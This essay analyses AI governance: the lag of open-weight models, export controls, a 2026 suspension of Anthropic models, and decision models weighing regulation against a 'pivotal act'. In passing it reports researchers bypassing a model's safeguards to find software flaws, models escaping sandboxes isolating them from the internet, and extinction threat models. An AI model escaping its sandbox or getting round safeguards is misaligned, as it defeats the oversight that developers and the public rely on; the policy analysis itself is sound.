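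The true lags may be longer than these. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. It found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the four-month lag would become seven or eight months. The analysis notes that some private testers may have run the open models on inferior outside services, which would exaggerate the difference. AISI also counts from a closed model's release, and the developer will have had the model for some time before that.

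These figures are not forecasts. In April 2026, two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. AISI says its July results cannot be used to predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

### What a few months are good for

A rule that eventually fails can still be worth having if it gives defenders time to prepare. Suppose a closed model learns in January to find serious flaws in common software, and an open model can do the same in June. If the law makes the developer withhold the January model from the public and lend it to the people who maintain the software, they have five months to find and repair the flaws. They would have no such head start if the developer published the weights in January. The restriction stops mattering in June, when anybody can have the capability. AISI also describes the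 lag between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders.

Anthropic did something similar without a law when it gave a group of large organisations early access to Mythos under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, objects in *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) that the first to benefit were companies like Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which could already protect themselves. The EU's cybersecurity agency spent weeks asking for access, and such delays make a six-month lead much less valuable to defenders.

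Fixes also have to reach the machines that need them. In October, researchers at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were already public but had not yet gone out to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and produced working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. So for a few days or weeks, a published fix may help attackers more than it helps the public. A critic quoted by The Next Web argues that hospitals cannot adapt as quickly as extortion gangs, which can change their methods in a week.

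Software companies can release a patch overnight, but nobody can do that for the human immune system, and a few months is very little time to develop and distribute a vaccine. A few months would also be of little use for alignment if Yudkowsky was right that the work could easily take thirty years.

Sacks worries about the same lag that gives defenders time. If America leads by six to nine months, a three-month approval process would use up between a third and a half of the lead, provided that Chinese developers carried on meanwhile. They may not be able to, because the White House says that Moonshot built K3 by distillation, training it on the answers of another company's model, Anthropic's Fable. If so, holding back the American model would also have delayed the Chinese one, as ChinaTalk argued of Chinese developers in general. But the White House has not shown how much distillation from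 Fable contributed to K3. It also made a separate claim about export-controlled chips, which Moonshot and Nvidia had not publicly addressed when Thorbecke wrote.

### Alexander's case for waiting

Scott Alexander accepts that open models can't be kept safe, but he does not want to ban them now. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimates that they lag about six months behind the leading companies' models and expects that gap to last. He argues that if those companies manage to align their own systems, the systems will have six months to warn people about what is coming and help them prepare. However, he also says that nobody currently knows how to align AI.

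His argument about crime relies on politics. He thinks governments dislike preparing for disasters but love reacting to them, so the first serious attack with an open model will bring a ban. He expects this to happen early, because AI will make terrorists twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He concedes that there may be no small attack to serve as a warning, since bioterrorism is rare and AI is progressing fast. He makes an exception for a hostile superintelligence, which would hide its intentions until it was ready.

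A late ban cannot recall the model that caused the alarm. Alexander partly answers this problem in a footnote, saying that people who hold an open model today can use it but lack the computing power to improve it. A ban would then freeze open models at their present level while the defenders' closed models kept improving. Cursor and Thinking Machines' work with Kimi K2.5 suggests that his claim is a little too strong. But both are established companies with money and data, and a government could easily find them.

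### What the law can reach

The EU's AI Act was meant to deal with this. It requires a foreign developer that puts a general-purpose model on the European market to appoint a representative there, and open models lose their exemptions once they are capable enough to pose a "systemic risk". The Act therefore formally covers Moonshot. CEPS argues that the problem is enforcement, and cites the Chinese company DeepSeek. Italy banned DeepSeek's app within 72 hours of its launch in January 2025, but Italians could still download the weights from Hugging Face. CEPS wants the EU to impose duties on such platforms and to test dangerous models itself instead of relying on developers' reports.

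Platform rules would stop some casual users, but not a determined person, who can find a copy elsewhere. Anyone who gets the file also needs the hardware to run it. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips. Most people who want to use a model of that size must rent the hardware from a cloud company, which regulators can locate and fine. This obstacle is temporary too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the leading ones within a year or less.

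American law is less well suited to stopping downloads. Stout (2026) points out in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that putting Moonshot on the government's Entity List would restrict what Americans sell to it, but would not stop anyone from downloading its models. The president's emergency economic powers do not cover "informational materials", an exception that courts relied on in 2020 when they blocked parts of the restrictions on TikTok. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* adds difficult cases, such as a Chinese model that an American start-up has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe.

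Many writers therefore want to control the resources a developer needs to build a model, before there are weights to copy. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks closed weights only gain time, but its *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) calls limits on access to computing power the only realistically enforceable option, because chips are scarce and traceable. Stout is more doubtful, and cites a study of a 2007 American export rule. The rule cut Chinese imports of the controlled goods at first, but it also led the affected firms to spend more on research and file more patents. He concludes that export controls gain time at best. He would rather make American companies guard access to their models, after Anthropic found that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

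The official account of K3 can support either conclusion. According to the White House, Moonshot used American chips it was not supposed to have, on servers in Thailand, and copied an American model through a service that was supposed to prevent this. If so, two controls failed. But the best-known model beyond American control would also have depended on two things that American companies sell, and stricter enforcement might have delayed it.

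China's government could also have stopped it. Ball wrote that he was surprised the Chinese state still allowed the release of models this good, and Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) notes that President Xi had just called for AI to remain under human control. Nobody can recall the weights once they are out, but every open model so far has come from a developer whose government could have forbidden publication. The open-weights argument establishes that one country's rule can't control another country's release. That is a serious objection to one country regulating alone, and it gives a government a reason to seek an agreement with its rivals.

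### The same premise in Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky also believes that a capability will spread soon after the leader has it, and *AGI Ruin* allowed about two years for five other developers to catch up. The measured lags are shorter, though they concern much weaker systems. Publishing the weights also removes the limit of five, since it gives the model to everyone who can afford to run it.

Howard cites Yudkowsky's proposal to bomb rogue data centres, and says that bombing and the surveillance of all computers would be "the only way" to get the compliance the white paper wanted. He means this as a reason to give up the attempt, whereas Yudkowsky proposed the bombing in earnest. They roughly agree on how much force it would take to stop the spread of powerful AI, but disagree about what happens if nobody stops it. Howard thinks most people will use powerful models to create and protect,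 and that a society with many capable defenders is safer than one that depends on a few companies. Yudkowsky thinks a single unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, however many defenders there were.

Mowshowitz applies the same reasoning to legislation. He argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no bill can both let anyone publish any open model and prevent catastrophes, so Congress must choose. Someone who expects open models to cause only more burglary and fraud can choose openness and use the lead time to improve defenses. But anyone who expects extinction has to stop the training run, because a rule that takes effect after publication comes too late. MIRI's draft agreement therefore limits chips and training instead of downloads.

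## Koonin and Abiri on whether states can regulate AI development

A limit on chips and training runs works only if the governments that matter adopt it and keep to it. Steven Koonin, a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Under Secretary for Science at the US Department of Energy, thinks they won't. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, thinks that if governments drop safety rules because they fear one another, they all end up less secure.

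### Regulating use and regulating development

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, complains that people who want to "regulate AI" confuse two tasks. Koonin considers it broadly feasible for a government to regulate how people within its borders use AI in hiring, lending, medical diagnosis or policing, and points out that the European Union and several American states already do. Regulating the research and large training runs that produce more capable models is much harder. Dozens of countries do such work, researchers publish their methods and anyone can rent computing power, so no single government can decide which capabilities exist.

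Others before Koonin had preferred to regulate uses of AI, for different reasons. The Washington Examiner's *Becoming ungovernable* (2023) argued that officials cannot foresee what AI will do, lack the resources to guard against every risk they do foresee, and will prioritise the risks that matter to their voters and donors. The article ends by endorsing rules for lenders and hospitals, but its objections apply to those rules too. Koonin's argument is more consistent because it depends mainly on what happens abroad.

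### Koonin's three obstacles

Koonin calls his first obstacle the verification problem. Inspectors can check for nuclear weapons because a bomb programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, rare materials and tests that shake the ground. Biological weapons are harder to detect, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and governments that vaccinate their own people before an attack leave traces. Koonin thinks AI development leaves no comparable signs. From outside, a rented computer cluster training a 70-billion-parameter model looks the same as one forecasting the weather, and "a bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory."

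Somebody might run or modify a small published model in a bedroom, but nobody trains a frontier model there, because that takes thousands of specialised chips. This is why MIRI's draft agreement starts with the chips. A cloud company also knows who rents its machines and for how long, even if satellite images can't show what the machines are computing. Koonin's argument is stronger about the future, since improved algorithms will let a smaller and less conspicuous cluster do the same work.

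Koonin argues that self-interest leads states to abandon agreements once compliance becomes burdensome. He cites the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris climate agreements, which fell far short of their goals. He expects an AI agreement to do worse, because a state that held back would lose military power as well as income. He also thinks democracies would comply visibly while authoritarian states could cheat in secret, so the agreement would mostly restrain the wrong countries.

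Koonin's remaining obstacle is that AI is useful. A country that gives up nuclear weapons loses only a weapon, but one that holds back AI also gives up better cancer diagnosis, new drugs and higher crop yields. He expects doctors, farmers and teachers to object, and doubts that any administration could resist them for long. He observes that popular opposition to AI in America is mostly about energy use, jobs, policing and the media, not whether the country should lead in development.

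Others at the Hoover Institution share Koonin's alarm but draw different conclusions from it. Koonin notes that the historian Niall Ferguson, in a companion paper, uses the record of nuclear arms control to argue for a rapid détente between the United States and China, based on limits to AI.

### How far the futility claim reaches

Koonin calls a comprehensive international treaty "futile," and his argument applies to any scheme to stop capable AI from being developed anywhere in the world. He makes a weaker claim about compulsory safety tests before release, which he calls unlikely to be effective because models have so many uses and change so quickly. He objects to rules that slow only Western developers because of their consequences. He assumes these rules would slow the companies they cover, which would give someone else the lead.

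He denies that governance is impossible or that domestic oversight is pointless. His "realist agenda" would require frontier developers operating in the United States to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, safety tests and incidents, and to give a government body confidential access to them. He sees merit in a proposal to supervise these companies as examiners supervise banks, with the power to demand changes before a problem becomes a public crisis. He also wants the government to protect infrastructure and model weights, keep American developers at the frontier, and fund interpretability research, which tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it will behave.

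Most of what Klonick and others asked for after the breaches of 2026 would fit this agenda. Citing Koonin for the view that regulating AI is hopeless leaves out half his paper.

Internationally, Koonin recommends narrow agreements, such as ones against using AI to design biological weapons or to attack the systems that control nuclear weapons. He models these on the screening of DNA orders. But that screening works because customers have to send the sequence to a company that can inspect it, and he acknowledges that nobody can tell from outside what a model is being trained to do. A ban on training AI to design pathogens would therefore face the same verification problem as a general treaty, though it might attract more support because few people would lose anything by it.

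Koonin also doubts how much power an examiner would have. A bank needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank, so it has to accept supervision. An AI company that found supervision intolerable, he writes, "could relocate, distribute, or open-source." The American government gave some reason to doubt this claim the month he published it.

### Abiri on the race to deregulate

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters think each month of extra speed adds more to national security than any oversight could, and they plan to write the rules after winning. Abiri accepts national security as the goal but thinks deregulation could achieve it only if a technological lead lasted, rules slowed developers enough to matter, and arriving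 first brought more security than hasty deployment took away.

Abiri has good evidence that leads are short. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The gap narrowed even though American AI companies attracted about $109 billion in private investment in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. He also cites two standard tests on which the gap nearly disappeared, but these are less persuasive because the leader runs out of room to improve as it nears the maximum score.

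A short lead could still be decisive. Abiri concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's lead let a country secure its infrastructure or make a military breakthrough. People who expect AI to start building its own successors have particular reason to think a few months could matter a great deal.

His evidence that rules do little to hold developers back is weaker. He cites British financial firms that reached the market 40% faster through a regulator's supervised trials, and studies of environmental rules that led companies to innovate. Neither case is much like training a frontier model. He also notes that China has had binding rules for generative AI since July 2023, and that Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months during a security assessment. This shows that Chinese developers do face rules, but six months is a long delay when a lead in AI lasts for months.

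The Chinese rules matter because American opponents of regulation often assume that China would never restrain itself. In January 2025 David Sacks welcomed the repeal of President Biden's order on AI. He complained that it had burdened American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same, and added, "Obviously not." He was wrong if he meant that China had no rules. But the Chinese rules apply to services offered to the public and largely govern content, so in Koonin's terms they regulate use more than development. They don't show that Beijing would accept a limit on training.

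Abiri sees a similar, though narrower, sacrifice in China. Its 2023 rules dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft, apparently to help Chinese developers. The United States rejects international caps on frontier models because authoritarian states would ignore them, while China warns against any arrangement that might contain its progress. So each loosens or withholds rules partly because of the other. Neither can keep a lead for long, so both end up with fewer safeguards and a rival that has the same dangerous capabilities. Abiri worries about cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then biological weapons, and eventually AI that nobody can control.

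Koonin and Abiri draw different but compatible conclusions from the rapid spread of AI. Koonin argues that a government cannot stop others from getting a capability, while Abiri argues that a government gains little by getting it first.

### When expecting failure produces it

Suppose two states each decide whether to regulate their developers. The invented numbers below measure how secure each state ends up, with state A's score first. Both do best if both regulate, and a state that regulates alone does worst.

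| | B regulates | B deregulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A deregulates** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A is sure that B will regulate, A should regulate too, since 4 is better than 3. If A is sure that B will not, A should deregulate and take 2 instead of 0. When A is uncertain, its choice depends on *p*, the probability it gives to B's regulating:

- A expects 4*p* if it regulates.
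- A expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it deregulates.

Regulating is better only when *p* is above two-thirds. At 75%, A expects 3 from regulating and 2.75 from deregulating, so it regulates. At 60%, the figures are 2.4 and 2.6, so it deregulates. B reasons the same way. If respected advisers persuade both governments that the chance is only 60%, both deregulate and score 2, although both would have preferred 4. The advisers will then appear to have been right, but their forecast helped cause the result.

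Pessimism doesn't always work this way. If the 3 becomes a 5, a state that races alone gains more than it would from shared restraint. State A then does better by deregulating no matter what B does, so trust doesn't help. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is close to how Koonin sees military AI. In that game a forecast of failure is correct, and a government that ignores it ends up with 0. Restraint can last only if something changes the scores, such as a penalty for cheating.

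Much of the disagreement between Koonin and Abiri therefore depends on whether that number is above or below 4. Abiri's evidence that leads are brief and hasty deployment is dangerous supports a number below 4. If he is also right that good rules hardly slow anyone down, the lone regulator's 0 is too low. If it were 2.5, each state should regulate even if the other never does. Abiri's advice that "the only way to win this game is not to play" requires something like this change, which depends on his weakest evidence.

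Koonin's verification problem affects *p*, because a government that cannot see what its rival is doing has little reason to be 70% confident that the rival will show restraint. Inspections would therefore help, even if they missed some cheating. Koonin's advice to maintain American leadership would probably have the opposite effect, because Chinese officials who read it would expect less restraint from America.

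### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Both used the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

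The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. Anthropic said the method was narrow and revealed only minor flaws that other public models could find. It later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight other models it tested could reproduce the one working attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic ran these tests itself, in its own defence, though government researchers agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong.

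On 26 June Commerce let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless requests.

Commerce relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export rule also lets the department tell a company in a private letter that it needs a licence, if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Officials had used such letters before, mainly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic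 Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls Commerce's action the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

It is doubtful that the law stretches so far, since a rule about the intelligence services of a few countries is an odd basis for excluding every foreigner. It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner types a question and reads the reply, because the model's weights never leave the company's servers. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of software is not an export. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. Commerce could answer that rivals copy a model by collecting its replies, so access gives away some of the technology. The Harvard Law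 Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this a considerable stretch, because the rules do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as an export, even though an engineer might, with effort, reconstruct its source code.

Anthropic complied, but objected to the procedure. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." This was a complaint about due process in the ordinary sense. Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers did. NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access* reports that Legion LegalTech,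 a Californian company with software developers in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to set the order aside as unlawful.

Outside lawyers also worried about the secrecy. Commerce had not published its order or its reasons, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted that some people suspected the government of singling out a company it was already fighting over military uses of AI. The article adds that Commerce may have had no tool except private orders to single companies, because there were no general safety rules for AI. In May 2025 the administration had announced that it was rescinding a rule on exports of model weights because it would have "stifled American innovation". A year later it acted without warning and on disputed authority, though a public rule might have let it do the same thing predictably. This supports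 Abiri's point that companies can move faster under clear rules than under sudden, unpredictable enforcement.

### What the suspension shows

The June order is strong evidence that a government can restrict a closed model run by a company within its territory. Commerce wrote one letter, and within hours nobody outside Anthropic could use the company's best models. Anthropic did not move abroad or publish the weights. It depends on American companies such as Amazon, a major investor that also supplies it with computing power, which gives the government leverage somewhat like the kind Koonin describes for banks. Koonin could reply that moving takes longer than eighteen days, and that a company facing permanent supervision might start to plan for it.

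The order restricted access to finished models but did not forbid Anthropic to train new ones, so it hardly affects Koonin's main claim about development. It may illustrate his point about control beyond the border, because one of the eight models that Anthropic says could reproduce the attack was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Commerce could not have withdrawn that model by writing to Anthropic. If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension did little to keep this ability from attackers, even though the company obeyed it completely.

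It is also unclear whether such an order would last. Rozenshtein observed at the time that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. That fits Koonin's view that useful technology is hard to hold back. But the government also got a better filter and promises of earlier access to future models, so it had reasons to end the ban besides pressure. A year-long ban, or one covering every American developer, would have been a much harder test.

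The episode also counts against the idea that fear of China always prevents American restraint. The administration had spent more than a year promising to remove obstacles for AI companies, yet it withdrew two of the country's most advanced models. It also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and AI Central reports that for twelve days the company offered the model only to partners the government had vetted. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Sam Altman as saying that extensive testing was not a bad idea, but that he didn't want the government "picking the customers". OpenAI agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen a competitor's models withdrawn, which probably made the request more persuasive.

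### From voluntary conduct to law

People who infer from the containment record that regulation is futile rely on how companies behaved when they were free to choose. They must also assume that a law would affect companies' incentives too little to change their behavior.

Suppose that isolating a model costs a company $10 million and saves it $4 million in accidents. The company will not isolate the model voluntarily, because it would lose $6 million. Now suppose a law imposes a $20 million penalty for failing to isolate it. If the company has a 50% chance of being caught, the expected penalty is $10 million, and isolating the model is cheaper. If the chance is only 10%, the expected penalty is $2 million, and the company will probably take the risk. In both cases, the company did not isolate the model before the law, so we cannot infer from that whether the law would work.

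A law that also binds competitors lowers the cost of the precaution too, as supporters of a ban point out.

Anthropic's conduct in June offers a rare comparison between a request and an order, which the history of voluntary containment can't provide. If Sacks's account is right, the company refused to withdraw Fable when officials asked, then withdrew it the day they ordered it to. The danger had not changed between the request and the order, and Anthropic still thought the government was mistaken. This is only one case, however, and Anthropic has not described the earlier request in the same way.

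The case was also easy for the government, since anybody with an account could see whether Fable was still running. A rule about sandboxes would be harder to enforce, because a breach may stay inside the company until somebody reports it. Inspectors and a duty to report would raise the chance of being caught, so such rules have a practical effect. A developer in another country may face no penalty, whatever inspectors know. The claim that law changes too little is most plausible for such a developer, unless its own government also regulates.

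## The premises compared, with a worked example

The writers discussed so far draw opposite conclusions from the failure of containment partly because they focus on different facts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes models that got round the controls isolating them from the internet, and calls their actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks. Someone worried about containment will notice the broken controls, while someone worried about alignment will ask why the models attacked them. But most of the disagreement comes from premises that a sandbox leak does little to test: how quickly a capability spreads, how great the danger is, whether people can align a powerful AI, and how valuable a delay is.

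Italics in the table mark an unstated premise, which the reader has to supply, sometimes from the same author's other writing.

| Argument | Sense of "containment failed" | Diffusion | Size of the danger | Feasibility of alignment | Value of delay | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky in *AGI Ruin* | It cannot hold a superintelligence | Five others catch up in about two years | Nearly certain extinction | Possible in principle, but not in time | Small, unless hardware and software progress stop | Somebody must perform a pivotal act |
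| Yudkowsky and Soares in If Anyone Builds It | Developers did not choose it, and it would not have worked | A reckless developer overtakes a careful one | Nearly certain extinction | Possible in principle, but not soon | Great, if the halt lasts long enough | Ban superintelligence worldwide |
| Mowshowitz and Alexander | Models broke out of sandboxes that developers had chosen | Open models follow within about a year | Grows as models improve | Nobody yet knows how | Great, if developers slow down together | Correct the training, and restrict AI meanwhile |
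| Barnett and colleagues | *Developers did not choose it* | Others soon invent what one inventor gives up | *Small enough to accept* | *Achievable through experience* | Negative, because it postpones cures | Full automation will come, so hasten it |
| Howard | *Developers did not choose it* | Powerful people will steal or rebuild the full model | Misuse, and too much power for a few companies | Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model is harmless | *Small, since the powerful get access anyway* | Regulate uses, not development |
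| Sacks | *Developers did not choose it* | China is six to nine months behind | Losing the race to China | *No reason to wait for it* | Negative | Do not require approval before release |
| Koonin | *Developers did not choose it* | Published methods and rented chips are available worldwide | Serious | Interpretability research may help | Negative if only Western developers slow down | Global control is futile, but domestic oversight is not |
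| Abiri | *None needed* | Technological leads are short | Cyberattacks now, perhaps uncontrollable AI later | *Uncertain* | Good rules cost little time | Keep safety rules |

The unstated premises matter most for Barnett and colleagues, whose essay on inevitability does not discuss catastrophe or alignment. Mowshowitz, who rejects their plan, writes in *You Better Mechanize* that their decision to found the company "seems highly overdetermined" given their other beliefs. He says they believe that AGI is fairly far off, that the problems will be remarkably easy, and that faster development won't make them harder. A reader who shares those beliefs has little need for the argument from the history of the telephone.

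### What the opposed camps share

Some people cite the containment record to argue for a pivotal act and others cite it to argue against regulation, but they share two premises. Both think that companies which would not isolate a chatbot are unlikely to accept stricter limits for long, and both expect that whatever one developer gives up, another will build. Both therefore see the record as evidence that restrictions are less likely to hold.

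They may both be lowering it too far, because the record mostly concerns companies that were under no legal duty. Diffusion may also be easier to influence than they assume. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 under a licence that requires any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before selling access to the model as a cloud service. Webster and Xu observe in *Kimi's Tightrope* that almost every cloud platform earns more than that. A government that wanted to keep K3 out of commercial cloud services could therefore forbid those agreements.

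This would not stop a company that wants to run K3 privately, or a criminal who ignores licences. But most people would still have to rent the hardware from a company that regulators can find. A restriction on K3 might therefore work quite well against ordinary customers but badly against the people governments most want to stop.

A low chance of success does not settle what to do. A patient with a fatal illness may sensibly try a drug that works one time in ten, though nobody should take it for a cold if it has serious side effects. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect effective regulation of AI to be "unusually difficult", even compared with earlier technologies that governments often failed to regulate well. They still want governments to start building the capacity to regulate it now, and they think AI optimists and pessimists should both agree, because the stakes are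 high and the uncertainty is deep.

### A small decision model

A calculation with invented numbers makes the point more exactly. The figures are illustrative, and nobody should take them for estimates.

Let *p* be the chance of a catastrophe if nobody does anything. A government can try a restriction, which holds with chance *q* = 0.1 and halves *p* if it does. The attempt costs 0.002, measured in the same unit as the risk. In other words, the lost income and other harms are as bad as an extra 0.2% chance of catastrophe. The government pays this cost whether or not the restriction holds, so

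gain from the restriction = 0.5*qp* − 0.002.

Alternatively, somebody can attempt a pivotal act. With chance *r* = 0.1 it succeeds and removes the danger. With chance *h* = 0.3 it misfires and causes a catastrophe. In the remaining 60% of cases it changes nothing, and the danger is still *p*. The total chance of catastrophe after an attempt is therefore *h* + (1 − *r* − *h*)*p*. Subtracting this from *p* leaves

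gain from the pivotal act = *rp* − *h*(1 − *p*).

The factor (1 − *p*) is there because a misfire makes things worse only if the world would otherwise have survived. The more likely someone thinks doom is, the less they expect to lose from a misfire.

| Chance of catastrophe if nobody acts | Gain from the restriction | Gain from the pivotal act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.043 | 0.06 | Pivotal act |
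| 0.1 | 0.003 | −0.26 | Restriction |
| 0.01 | −0.0015 | −0.296 | Do nothing |

The restriction has the same 10% chance of holding in every row. Three people could agree on the containment record and on how rarely restrictions hold, yet one could recommend a pivotal act, another a law, and the third inaction. With these numbers, doing nothing is best when *p* is below 4%, the restriction is best between 4% and about 85%, and the pivotal act is best above that.

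### Which conclusions are fragile

The case for the pivotal act depends heavily on *q*. If the restriction has a 20% chance of holding instead of 10%, its gain at *p* = 0.9 rises to 0.088, which is more than the pivotal act's 0.06. At that *p*, the restriction becomes the better choice once *q* passes about 14%. At *q* = 0.2, the pivotal act is best only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe above 99%. The restriction is still best at *p* = 0.1, and doing nothing is still best at *p* = 0.01. An accurate value of *q* therefore matters most to someone who expects disaster, but a history of what companies did voluntarily isn't enough to tell whether *q* is 10% or 14%.

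Changing *h*, the chance of a misfire, has less effect on which option is best. Yudkowsky remarks in *AGI Ruin* that a team that could make an AI less than almost certain to kill everyone could probably get the chance below 5% with only slightly more effort. With *h* = 0.05, the pivotal act's gain at *p* = 0.9 rises to 0.085, so it remains the best choice. At *p* = 0.1 it still loses 0.035, and *h* would have to be below 0.008 for it to beat the restriction. But the lower *h* does make the act the best choice for people with more moderate fears, since it now wins whenever *p* exceeds 0.48.

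It is hard to see how anyone could establish such a low figure beforehand. Yudkowsky himself points out that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all the GPUs, because people will notice.

The amount of harm the restriction does matters most in the middle row. By Barnett's estimate of the lives that AI-driven medicine might save, a year's delay does up to 0.0125 of harm. If the restriction does that much, its net value at *p* = 0.1 is −0.0075, and doing nothing becomes the best choice. At *p* = 0.9 the pivotal act was already ahead, so the greater harm doesn't change the best choice. Less harm can reverse the result in the bottom row, since an equally effective rule that did only 0.0004 of harm would be just worth having at *p* = 0.01.

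A restriction postpones cures by a year only if it actually delays AI by a year. If the government incurs the loss *c* only when the restriction holds, the gain becomes *q*(0.5*p* − *c*). The chance of success, *q*, then affects the size of the gain but not whether there is one. With Barnett's value of 0.0125 for *c*, such a restriction is worth trying whenever *p* is above 2.5%, even if it has only one chance in a thousand of holding.

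Sacks and Koonin have a reason to reject this version. They expect American companies to obey a restriction while foreign ones carry on, so that it fails and the United States bears all the harm. Koonin warns that attempts at comprehensive control would "impose costs on compliant actors" and produce only an illusion of safety. Their opposition depends on this harm as well as on futility, since a restriction that might fail but did no damage would still be worth trying.

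The model favours the pivotal act by keeping *r* and *h* fixed as *p* rises. People who put *p* at 90% usually do so because they think alignment is very hard. If it is, an aligned AI is less likely to be available for the act, and the attempt is more likely to misfire. With *r* = 0.02 and *h* = 0.5, the act loses 0.032 at *p* = 0.9, while the restriction still gains 0.043.

This is Christiano's objection in numbers, and it helps explain why MIRI could change its strategy without becoming much less worried. Its staff lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, which lowers *r*, and became slightly more hopeful about international agreements, which raises *q*. The pivotal act remains the better choice only for someone who expects a catastrophe caused mainly by other developers' carelessness and thinks a careful developer could align its own AI.

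### What the model leaves out

A restriction that holds may do more than halve the danger, because researchers can use the delay to work on alignment. Suppose their work halves the remaining danger again. The gain becomes 0.75*qp* − 0.002, or 0.0655 at *p* = 0.9, which is more than the gain from the pivotal act. Yudkowsky would be cautious about this step. In *AGI Ruin* he says people have to solve alignment both before a deadline and on the first critical try, and he thinks either condition alone would be a terrible challenge by historical standards. A delay gives researchers more time but not a second try, so how much it helps depends on whether they can learn enough from weaker systems. Christiano and Kraus believe they can, but Yudkowsky doubts it.

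A government can also adopt several restrictions together. If it tries five, and each independently has a 10% chance of holding, there is a 41% chance that at least one holds. If each one that holds halves the remaining danger, the five together gain about 0.19 at *p* = 0.9, after subtracting the downsides of all five. This is three times the gain from the pivotal act. But the figure is too optimistic, because the same hostile president or commercial pressure could defeat all five, and two rules may guard against the same danger.

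The model also leaves out how the rest of the world would react. Critch expects competitors to race harder and take more risks once they learn that a laboratory plans to destroy their hardware. If the plan alone raised *p* from 0.90 to 0.95, the pivotal act's gain would fall from 0.06 to 0.03, less than the restriction's gain. One country's restriction may also encourage another to adopt its own, or to continue development in the hope of taking the lead.

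Within a single country, a badly placed rule can make matters worse. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* models two companies that share revenue, one that builds a general-purpose AI and one that adapts it for a particular use. Weak rules that apply only to the adapting company can reduce safety, perhaps because the builder then leaves the safety work to that company. Stronger, well-placed rules can avoid this. The finding matters for those who, like Howard and Koonin, prefer to regulate how people use AI, because the easiest rules to pass may be weak ones of this sort. In the small model with *p* = 0.1, if a failed restriction raised the danger by one percentage point, the expected harm would be 0.009, three times the gain from trying the restriction.

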